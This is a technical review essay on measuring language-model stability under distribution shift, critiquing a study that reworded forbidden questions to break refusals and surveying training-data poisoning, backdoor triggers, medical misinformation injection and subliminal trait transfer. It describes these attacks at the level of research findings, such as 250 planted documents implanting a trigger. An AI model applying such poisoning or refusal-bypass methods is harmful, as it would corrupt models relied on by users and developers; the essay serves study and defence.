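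In the COVID-19 data, logistic regression's two most sensitive features were being at least 70 and being under 40. The model was very accurate for the youngest and oldest patients, but its macro F1 scores, which weight deaths and survivals equally, were low for both groups. It tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group raised these scores substantially for both groups.

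These discoveries are the best evidence that the criterion can help a developer. However, a model can be highly sensitive to a feature without being less accurate for the people who have it, and Blanchet and colleagues don't name the worst-served racial group in the main text.

The alterations may not describe possible people either. A chart in the conference version, *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024), shows scores of a few thousandths for the most sensitive features. If the data record race as 0 or 1 for each category, switching someone's category has a squared distance of 1. With the penalties used, reweighting would then incur a smaller penalty than any such switch, and every feature would have the same score of about 0.033 for a model with 82% accuracy. Scores as low as a few thousandths would require fractional values, such as a person recorded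 as 10% American Indian. Such alterations may still show where a model is fragile, but they are not a very convincing description of how data could change.

### Setting the exchange rate

Like other stability scores, the combined criterion needs no radius, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) counts as an advantage over worst-case risk. But it requires choosing the ratio of $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ instead. Blanchet and colleagues explain what $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ do and test several pairs of values, but they offer no rule for choosing a pair.

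The choice of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can decide which of two models is more stable. For example, a second model might fail three of the questions in the ten-question example but answer the other seven correctly under every rewording. With $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$, its stability is 0.174, three times that of the original model. With $\theta_1=5$ and $\theta_2=1.25$, its stability is 0.109, compared with 0.133 for the original. The ranking reverses when $\theta_1$ is about 3.2 times $\theta_2$. The reversal comes only from the evaluator's view of whether users are more likely to rephrase their questions or to ask different ones.

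No choice of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is neutral. Setting $\theta_1=\theta_2$ equates one unit of KL divergence with one unit of distance between texts, which depends on the embedding. If another embedding places every failing rewording at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the penalty for rewording falls tenfold. The penalty for reweighting depends on the function $\phi$. Raising the failing pair's share to half gives an average $\phi$ of 0.223 for the KL version but 0.563 for the squared version, so the same $\theta_2$ penalizes reweighting two and a half times as much in the squared version. The published values also depend on the sum of $1/\theta_1$ and $1/\theta_2$, which is 5 in the experiments and 1 in Li's slides. At the same ratio of $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, scores are therefore five times as large on the slides' scale.

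An operator could set the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from records of past traffic. Suppose that in a typical month the wording of questions moves by 0.02 and the mix of topics changes by a KL divergence of 0.05. Setting $\theta_1=1/0.02=50$ and $\theta_2=1/0.05=20$ then makes a typical month of either kind of change count as 1. With these weights, the model in the ten-question example has a stability of 1.4, so the smallest change that brings it to 50% errors is about as large as 1.4 typical months of one kind of drift.

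This gives operators a practical way to interpret the score, but the score is not a forecast. Ordinary drift doesn't specifically shift toward questions the model gets wrong, as the most sensitive distribution does, so the model would probably last much longer than 1.4 months. Past drift is also hard to measure, because transport distances between samples are noisy and the KL divergence between topics depends on how the topics are defined.

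Without such records, it makes sense to calculate the score for many relative weightings of the two kinds of change and see whether the models' ranking stays the same. Blanchet and colleagues do this in a limited way by comparing their three training methods at both extremes and at one point in between. If one model scores highest at every weighting, the choice of model doesn't depend on the weighting.

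### Separate limits for small and large changes

Another approach sets a separate limit for each kind of change, so that no one has to convert one into the other. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use the distance

$$\mathrm{LP}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\pi\big(\|z-z'\|>\varepsilon\big),$$

which is the smallest share of probability that must move further than $\varepsilon$ to turn $P$ into $Q$. This is itself a transport distance, with a cost of 0 for any move up to $\varepsilon$ and 1 for any longer move. The Lévy–Prokhorov set contains all distributions for which this share is at most $\rho$.

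They prove that the set contains exactly the distributions an adversary can produce by moving every item by up to $\varepsilon$, then replacing a fraction $\rho$ of the probability with anything. In the combined criterion, by contrast, the penalty for rewording keeps growing with distance, and the adversary can only reweight texts that are already in the test.

Under 0/1 loss, the worst-case risk over a Lévy–Prokhorov set follows at once from this description, provided that the model fails on at least one possible input:

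$$\overline R(\varepsilon,\rho)=\min\Big\{1,\ \rho+\frac1n\,\#\{i:d_i\le\varepsilon\}\Big\}.$$

For the ten questions, the risk is 30% when $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\rho=0.1$, since no fragile question is close enough to fail. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 makes all four fragile questions fail and increases the risk to 70%. Like the combined criterion, this formula depends only on the distances $d_i$.

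The parameter $\rho$ describes contamination better than subpopulation shift. It raises every model's error rate by the same amount, up to a maximum of 100%, because the adversary can replace that fraction of the data with inputs the model gets wrong. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues trace the difference between the two kinds of change to how fast $\phi(w)$ grows for large weights. For KL divergence, the ratio $\phi(w)/w$ grows without limit, and the worst-case distribution uses only texts from the original data. For total variation, the ratio stays bounded, and the worst-case distribution can put probability on the most harmful text even if it appears nowhere in the data.

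Aolaritei and colleagues developed these sets for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. The method scores how badly each possible answer fits and keeps those with scores below a cutoff, normally about the 90th percentile of the scores of right answers in past data. That guarantee can fail when the data change. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to planning, shows how the two parameters separately correct the cutoff. The fraction $\rho$ raises the percentile, so 3% contamination turns the 90th into the 93rd. The distance $\varepsilon$ then adds to the cutoff the largest change in score that a small alteration can cause. If $\rho$ is more than 10%, no percentile is high enough, and only a set that includes every possible answer is sure to keep the guarantee.

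Separate limits avoid the exchange rate, but they don't produce a single score either. For the original ten-question model, the smallest contamination $\rho$ that reaches the 50% threshold is 0.3 if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1, and 0 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or more. For the model that fails three questions but withstands every rewording, it is 0.2 in both cases. The original is therefore more robust only if users keep close to the test's wording. To choose between the models, an evaluator still has to judge how likely a rewording of 0.1 is.

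## What happened when the combined criterion was applied to language models?

Liu and colleagues applied the combined criterion to eight open language models and presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. They found that the ranking of the models changed with the penalties for rewording and reweighting, and with the error threshold. This is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. The cost function as printed contradicts its stated purpose, and the main example compares two nearly tied models, one of which also wrote the rewordings.

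### How the study worked

The eight models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2, plus Mistral-7B v0.2, DeepSeek-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Qwen2-7B. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than current commercial models.

The first task used a random sample of 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a data set made for training models to follow instructions. The second used 330 forbidden questions, 30 from each of 11 scenarios such as fraud, hate speech and legal advice. On the Alpaca questions, the loss was 1 for a wrong answer. The model was supposed to refuse the forbidden questions, so the loss there was 1 if it answered. GPT-4 judged the responses in both tasks.

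Liu and colleagues considered only a fixed number of natural-sounding rewordings per question, to avoid relying on gradients and single-token changes, which tend to produce unnatural text. For ordinary questions, Vicuna-13B generated more challenging versions with the same meaning, GPT-4 graded the tested model's answers to them, and the process repeated. Each rewording had a loss of 0 or 1 and a distance from the original question. The distance was based on embeddings and length, or was infinite if GPT-4 found a change of meaning. The dual formula uses these losses and distances to calculate the stability score.

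Once the losses and distances are known, calculating the score for a new threshold or new values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ requires no further calls to the model. This let the researchers plot two sets of curves. In one, they held the threshold at 50% errors and varied $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. In the other, they set $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$ and varied the threshold.

### Rankings that depend on the prices and the threshold

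The models' curves cross at many points. When the penalty for rewording is infinite, the most accurate model ranks first. As the penalty falls, the distance from each question to a rewording that the model gets wrong counts for more. If two curves cross once as the penalties vary, one model makes fewer errors on the original questions and the other is more robust to rewording. Liu and colleagues don't report the original error rates, so it is hard to tell how much the curves add to an ordinary accuracy test.

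Liu and colleagues compare stability with the success rate, which is the share of questions for which the search found a version that made the model fail. On the forbidden questions, the success rate was 84.2% for Vicuna-13B and 86.4% for ChatGLM2, so Vicuna appears slightly more robust. (The paper calls the second model ChatGLM2-7B here and ChatGLM2-6B elsewhere, presumably by mistake.) But Vicuna had the lower stability for thresholds between 10% and 20%. They conclude that the quality of the rewordings matters as well as their number, since a near copy of the question counts as much toward the success rate as a much longer text.

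The two measures can disagree because a success rate counts every question the search managed to break, while stability at a threshold of 10% depends mainly on the 33 questions closest to failure. If a few of Vicuna's failures needed very little rewording, its stability would be low at that threshold even if the search broke fewer questions overall.

However, the success rates are too close to rank these two models with much confidence. They correspond to 278 and 285 of the 330 questions, and the gap of seven is less than one standard error if we treat the results as independent. Liu and colleagues don't mention repeating the search, so the order of the stability curves could also be due to chance.

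Mistral-7B was exceptionally stable on ordinary questions compared with the other 7B models but much weaker on forbidden ones. The researchers call this a tradeoff and suggest that Mistral's grasp of nuance makes it easier to manipulate. One model isn't much evidence for a tradeoff, and its developer may have put less effort into training it to refuse. Llama 2 would have been a useful comparison because it almost never answered forbidden questions, but Liu and colleagues don't discuss how stable it was on ordinary ones. Some tradeoff is unavoidable at the extreme, since a model that refuses every question is perfectly stable on forbidden questions but useless on ordinary ones.

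### What the printed cost would measure

The cost as printed uses cosine similarity, but Liu and colleagues presumably meant 1 minus the similarity. The table shows both versions of the cost, each multiplied by the length ratio, for some invented rewordings.

| Replacement for a question | Similarity | Length ratio | Printed cost | Cost with 1 − similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
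| Close paraphrase | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loose paraphrase | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Loose paraphrase, twice as long | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Loose paraphrase, five times as long | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Among replacements of the same length that GPT-4 accepts as the same question, the *least* similar one counts as the smallest change under the printed formula. A model that fails on close paraphrases would therefore appear more stable than one that fails only on loose ones.

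The error would also make the score depend much less on the threshold. In the ten-question example, suppose every question has a rewording of the same length with similarity 0.9. With $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$, the stability at a 50% threshold should be 0.058, but the printed cost makes it 1.8 because the lowest-cost version of each question adds $2\times0.9$. The score would be the same at any threshold from 0 to 60%, since rewording all ten questions has a lower cost than leaving them unchanged and produces six errors.

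The final formula has another problem, because its maximum covers only the rewordings and omits the original question. Taken literally, it requires the adversary to reword even a question that the model already gets wrong, and to incur the cost of doing so. Both problems are probably slips in writing, because they contradict the paper's remark that an infinite $\theta_1$ leaves only reweighting. That remark holds only if the original question is available at zero cost. But the similarity appears in the definition, the dual and the final formula, and Liu and colleagues don't say which version they computed.

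If the code did use the cost formula as printed, some of the rankings might still hold. The last two rows of the table are in the same order under both formulas because length accounts for most of the difference between those rows. The rankings would be most affected where failing rewordings are about as long as the originals.

Even with the corrected cost, the choice of distance measure can change the ranking. Rauba and colleagues assume that distances between embeddings match human judgements of similarity up to a monotone transformation, one that preserves their order. But stability is calculated by adding distances, so it depends on their sizes as well as their order. Suppose model A needs two rewordings at cosine distance 0.1 to reach the threshold, and model B needs one at 0.01 and one at 0.25. The totals are 0.20 and 0.26, so B is more stable. If an evaluator instead scales the embedding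 vectors to length 1 and measures the straight-line distance between them, each distance is proportional to the square root of the cosine distance. Leaving out the constant factor, the totals are 0.63 and 0.60, so A is more stable, although both measures put the rewordings in the same order of similarity.

Liu and colleagues don't name the version of OpenAI's embedding model or the tokenizer they used to count tokens, so other researchers can't reproduce the exact distances.

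### Failures that the search may have missed

A limited search can substantially overstate a model's stability. In the ten-question example, if the search finds failing rewordings for only two of the four fragile questions, the score at $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$ rises from 0.058 to 0.090, an increase of about 55% with no change in the model.

In this study, the gap could be large even for questions where the search did make the model fail. The search looked for rewordings that caused a failure, and nothing in its description suggests that it favoured those closest to the original. It could stop at a distant failure and miss a closer one. Liu and colleagues defend the search by pointing to its high success rate and the small number of attempts it needed. This shows that it found failures efficiently, but not that the failures were close, which is what the score depends on.

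The search may also have been better at finding failures in some models than in others. Vicuna-13B wrote the rewordings and was one of the models tested. A model may be unusually good at finding wordings that affect itself, which could have contributed to Vicuna's low stability at thresholds of 10% to 20%. Pooling rewordings from several unrelated models would reduce this problem.

The researchers left Llama 2 out of the forbidden-question task because its two versions were extremely hard to break. The criterion can handle such models, as long as the search makes the model fail on at least one question. If rewording makes a model fail on only 5% of questions, the adversary must also raise the share of those questions from 5% to 50% to reach a 50% threshold. That shift has a KL divergence of 0.83, so with $\theta_2=2$ the stability is at least 1.66. Including Llama 2 would have shown whether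 the score clearly separates a robust model from fragile ones, which is an easier and more basic test than ordering models with similar success rates.

### Wrong verdicts and random answers

The study used GPT-4 to guide the search for rewordings, decide whether they kept the original meaning, and set the loss for the final score. An error in a GPT-4 verdict can therefore affect both which rewordings the search produces and how the study scores them.

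A search for failures tends to accumulate false ones. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of correct answers as failures. After 20 rewordings of a question that the model always answers correctly, the chance of at least one false failure is 33%. A single false failure can greatly lower the stability score because the score depends on the nearest failure. If the judge wrongly reports that one of the four solid questions fails at a distance of 0.02, the ten-question model's score falls from 0.058 to 0.042. These errors make a model look less stable, while a limited search makes it look more stable, and nobody knows which effect was larger here.

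*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how serious judge errors can be. Its researchers collected 6,642 responses to harmful requests that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and human labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The initial filter selected difficult cases, so the judges' accuracy on all responses would be higher, and none of the judges was GPT-4. Even so, the results are a warning for any study that stops at the first reported failure. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for judge errors. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per question before counting that question as a failure.

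GPT-4 can also make mistakes when deciding whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. If it accepts a rewording that asks something harmless, a model that answers it has not failed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, checked for a similar problem by comparing models' recommendations on original and altered cases only where the majority verdict of physicians stayed the same. DeepSeek models still lost an average of 14.2 percentage points and Qwen models 13.0, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost 1.3. Most of the models' loss of performance remained, so accidental changes of meaning explain little of it in that study. Such changes are more likely to affect a search for failures, and Liu and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4's decisions against human ones.

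The tested models also add randomness. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four open models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words). The possible verdicts were refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received different verdicts across the 20 runs. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average share of such requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

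For Llama 3.1 8B, a single verdict matched the majority of all 20 verdicts in 92.5% of cases. At a temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next word, a single verdict matched the majority of five runs in 98.7% of cases. At a temperature of 1, the figure was 90.3%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the single verdict was part of the majority it was compared with.

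Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in all five runs at temperature 0 for 154 requests, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts on those identical answers differed for nine of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdicts differed for only one of 643 such requests. Haiku and a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, both judged responses from two models and agreed on 89.1% of them.

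Liu and colleagues don't say how many answers they sampled per question or at what temperature. If they sampled only one, their score could count an occasional failure as an effect of the rewording. Using the share of failures over repeated answers as the loss would reduce this problem, and the dual formula would still work unchanged. This would require many more calls to the model and the judge, but it is probably the most useful improvement to the study's design.

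### Related tests of newer models

There appears to be no published replication of the study on newer models, although researchers have tested some newer models with related measures. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 grade-school maths problems at up to five levels of severity. The distance between an altered problem and the original was 1 minus their character similarity, so an unchanged problem has a distance of zero, as it should. Separate automated checks tested whether the altered problems were valid, and 21% of the 5,673 candidates failed at least one.

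The table shows accuracy on the original problems and on altered ones, with larger changes weighted more heavily. Golsefid calls the weighted accuracy "stability", but it doesn't measure the smallest change.

| Change to the problems | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
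| Typos and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

In Golsefid's tests, GPT-4o mini was more accurate than Phi-4-mini on the original problems but less accurate on versions with irrelevant sentences or padding. This supports Liu and colleagues' main claim that the ranking of models depends on the kind of change, without relying on their cost function. It doesn't confirm their particular rankings, because Golsefid tested different models and measured average accuracy under fixed kinds of change.

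Golsefid's "collapse point", the lowest severity at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline, is closer to a stability score. All four models reached it under conflicting instructions, and none did under paraphrasing. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences. Because the threshold is relative, o4-mini collapses below 78% accuracy and Phi-4-mini below 58%. Liu and colleagues use the same error threshold for every model, so a weak model starts closer to it. Their method suits an operator who can tolerate a certain number of errors, while Golsefid's is better for a developer who wants to separate fragility from low ability.

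The results for conflicting instructions also show how much the criterion depends on its check of meaning. GPT-4 might classify a maths problem followed by an instruction to solve it wrongly as a different question. The criterion of Liu and colleagues would then give this change an infinite cost and exclude it, even though it was the only change in the table that made every model collapse.

Small samples remain a problem in this work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score for GPT-4o mini based on how much small edits alter its output probabilities. Over 20 prompts, the mean was 0.115 and the standard deviation was 0.139. That gives a standard error of about 0.03, so the average over a larger set of similar prompts could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.18. Comparing two models with similar scores would require many more prompts.

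*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on six data sets to see whether a model's results vary enough between them to reverse the rankings. It uses its own scores for several aspects of behaviour and doesn't calculate a smallest distributional change.

*How Stable Is the Next Token?* avoids searching for rewordings by measuring how far a model's internal state can move before its leading prediction for the next token changes significantly. This is also a smallest-change measure, but it measures change in the internal state, so it doesn't tell an operator how much users would have to reword their questions. The score also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a model can score high on a stable but wrong prediction.

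## What does a small distance between clean and corrupted training data guarantee?

The stability scores discussed so far keep the model fixed and change its test data. Corrupted training data changes the model itself, so a small distance between the clean and corrupted data guarantees much less. At best, it limits how much the model's average error on clean data can rise. It does not limit errors on a particular topic or phrase, which a few hundred documents in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens can strongly affect. Stronger guarantees exist, but they depend on the number of altered records rather than how much the text has changed, and they take a lot of computation for language models.

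### From a fixed model to a retrained one

For a fixed model $f$ whose loss lies between 0 and 1, total variation limits the change in risk just as it does for 0/1 loss. Transport distance gives a similar bound if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between texts. For any coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$,

$$|R_Q(f)-R_P(f)|=\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(z')-\ell(z)]\big|\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[d(z,z')],$$

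and the cheapest coupling turns the right-hand side into $L\,W_1(P,Q)$.

Neither bound applies to a model $f'$ retrained on a corrupted distribution $\tilde P$. The losses of $f'$ differ from those of $f$ on the same text, so even text that the corruption leaves unchanged can contribute to the change in risk.

An extra assumption about training rescues part of the guarantee. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary distribution $Q$, so that $\tilde P=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$, and training finds the model with the lowest risk on $\tilde P$. Since losses lie between 0 and 1,

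$$(1-\varepsilon)R_P(f')\le R_{\tilde P}(f')\le R_{\tilde P}(f)\le(1-\varepsilon)R_P(f)+\varepsilon.$$

The clean risk therefore rises by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 1.01 percentage points for 1% contamination.

Language models don't quite meet the assumption, because their training minimises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, and stops before reaching a minimum. The guarantee also applies only to an average. With 1% contamination, a model could start failing on every question from a group that makes up 1% of the traffic and still satisfy the guarantee. Whoever wrote the corrupted texts may have chosen that group.

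### An arbitrary share of the data

The mixture $\tilde P$ is called the Huber contamination model. It limits only the share $\varepsilon$, so $Q$ can be arbitrarily far from $P$. Robust statistics studies estimates that no choice of $Q$ can move very far. If 10% of a data set is arbitrary, its mean can be anything, but its median must lie between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the clean data. If the clean data are normally distributed, the median is therefore within 0.14 standard deviations of its clean value.

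Collecting more data doesn't remove this error. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, point out that a growing sample of noisy data converges to the corrupted distribution, not the clean one. Their method for making decisions from noisy data requires a known noise process, such as random numbers added to protect privacy. It considers only clean distributions that the noise would turn into something close to the observed data. Developers sometimes know roughly how often labels or preferences are wrong, and robust training can use that information, but nobody has such a description of everything wrong with web text.

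Capping extreme values at some level $\tau$ also limits the influence of corrupted data. A higher cap preserves more of the rare genuine values but lets each corrupted value shift the mean further. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out this tradeoff. If the chance that a clean value exceeds $u$ falls like $u^{-q}$, the cap biases the mean by about $\tau^{-(q-1)}$, while corruption shifts it by up to about $\varepsilon\tau$. The two errors are equal at $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, which leaves an error of about $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$. For $q=3$ and 1% corruption, this is 0.046, ignoring constants. The error is nearly five times the corrupted share because a cap low enough to exclude all corruption would also cut off too much genuine data.

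These results protect an overall average. A language model's answer to a question probably depends most on the training texts relevant to that question, so the contamination that matters is local. Among the texts in some set $A$, such as those that mention a certain drug, the corrupted share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,Q(A)}{(1-\varepsilon)P(A)+\varepsilon\,Q(A)}.$$

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains three about a rare drug, and someone adds seven that give the wrong dose. The total variation distance between the old and new corpora is about 0.000007, but 70% of the new corpus's documents about the drug are wrong. If the old corpus had contained no documents about the drug, that share would be 100%, however small the distance.

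### Random noise can be common and nearly harmless

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) on a web corpus of 8 billion tokens with random tokens added. On clean text, 5% noise raised the loss by only about 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. The gap shrank when they compared models after equal amounts of clean text, so part of the rise occurred because the noisy models had trained on less clean text in the same number of steps.

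The small effect is less surprising given how a perfect model of the mixture would behave. It would give every clean passage at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the probability that a perfect model of clean text gives it, so its loss on the whole passage would be at most $\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ higher. With 20% noise, the increase is at most 0.22, or about 0.0002 per token for passages of 1,024 tokens. Real models have limited capacity and training time, so their loss increases more. The calculation holds for any contamination, including deliberately planted documents, so the loss on clean text is a poor way to detect them.

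Ru and colleagues also tested the models' internal features on four text-classification tasks. With a linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.16% for the model trained on clean text and 71.26% for the one trained with 20% noise. It fell to 69.78% for the model trained with 5% noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, even though this noise raised the loss on clean text less than uniform noise did. They conclude that the loss can fail to reflect damage to performance on later tasks. However, the drop disappeared with a small neural network as the classifier, so this evidence is fairly weak.

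Halder and colleagues measured the harm from random corruption at several values of $\varepsilon$, using OLMo-style open language models. They paired each model trained on corrupted data with a matching model trained on clean data, and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number and both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training time.

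This is odd because the simplest theory predicts $a=2$. If training reaches the minimum of a smooth loss that curves upwards in every direction, corruption moves the parameters by about

$$-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,$$

where $H$ describes the curvature and $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the corrupted and clean losses. Near a minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of this movement, so a tenth of the corruption should do a hundredth of the harm. Halder and colleagues get fractional exponents from a simplified regression model with heavy-tailed data and a cap like the one above. With plenty of data, the exponent is $2-2/q$, but it is $q/(q+2)$ if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. For $q=3$, a tenth of the corruption then does about a twentieth of the harm in the first case and a quarter in the second. They suggest that limited training time acts as the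 cap in language models, but this remains a hypothesis.

### A few planted documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

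One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They raised the perplexity of the triggered text by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. The models wrote normally without the trigger. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, so the effect stayed about the same while the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The corrupted share of Ru and colleagues' noisiest corpus was 125,000 times the share for the largest model.

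Local contamination is a simple explanation. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, planted documents make up 100% of the texts that contain it, and adding more clean text doesn't dilute them. But local contamination doesn't explain why the number of planted documents needed is between 100 and 250, or why it doesn't depend on model size. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

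They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. They planted examples meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted behaviour through those later stages. With planted documents at 0.1% of the corpus, the success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after the first round of fine-tuning and 20.0% at the end. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the behaviour appeared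 on at most 1.4% of prompts at the end. Each rate had only one run, but the results suggest that 250 documents are not enough for some kinds of behaviour to survive.

Unlike a backdoor, which needs someone to type its trigger, false information in the training data can affect answers to ordinary questions. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) showed that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models still matched clean ones on the open benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate medical models.

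The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists those benchmarks, which include 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 4,183 from Indian entrance exams. It also describes models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 31.4 billion tokens with 0.5% or 1% misinformation, and models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports the result for the smallest share of misinformation: replacing one million of 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%. This is far milder than a collapse into gibberish. The corpus also contained much sound medical text, mostly from PubMed, so the local share of misinformation was probably well below 100%.

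### Traits that the text doesn't mention

The planted documents in these studies had visibly strange or false content, but Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that models can also pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

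A sequence such as "412, 533, 654" means the same thing whether or not the model that wrote it was instructed to love cats, so the transport distance between the two sets of sequences should be close to zero under an embedding that represents meaning. Total variation could in principle detect the difference, because the instruction changes how often the teacher picks certain digits. Nief and colleagues cite work in which the effect vanished when training ignored the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. But finding these tokens requires access to both models, and someone inspecting a data set usually has access to neither.

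The training procedure strongly affects how much of the trait passes on. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added matrix whose rank limits how complex the change can be. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which here identified the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

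| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

At LoRA rank 8, a student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies under that prompt and in 0.9% under the other prompt. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights, and Llama 3.1 never showed it. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. That may be too broad, since Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. Either way, the distance between data sets can't predict these results by itself,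 because it would be the same at every rank.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits pass most consistently between models derived from the same original, but can also pass between different models if the teacher's replies cover a broad range of subjects. It also describes a variant that needs no new text and instead selects examples from an existing collection of preferred and rejected replies by how well they agree with a biased teacher. This selection is a subpopulation shift, since every example is genuine and only the proportions change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups such methods as "covert influence", in which a human reader or a language model judge finds little or no trace of the trait in the training data.

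### Guarantees that count altered records

#### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability is a property of a training procedure, unlike the stability scores in earlier sections, which describe a finished model. A procedure has stability coefficient $\beta$ if replacing any one training record changes the loss on any input by at most $\beta$. Replacing $k$ records therefore changes the loss by at most $k\beta$, whatever the new records contain.

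Some training procedures have a very small $\beta$. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ records, the total objective curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, and each record's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the parameters. Replacing one record then moves the minimum by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, so $\beta\le2L^2/(\lambda n)$. For $k$ replaced records, the bound is $(2L^2/\lambda)(k/n)$, where $k/n$ is the corrupted share. Under these conditions, a small corrupted share guarantees a small effect, even on a prompt with a trigger.

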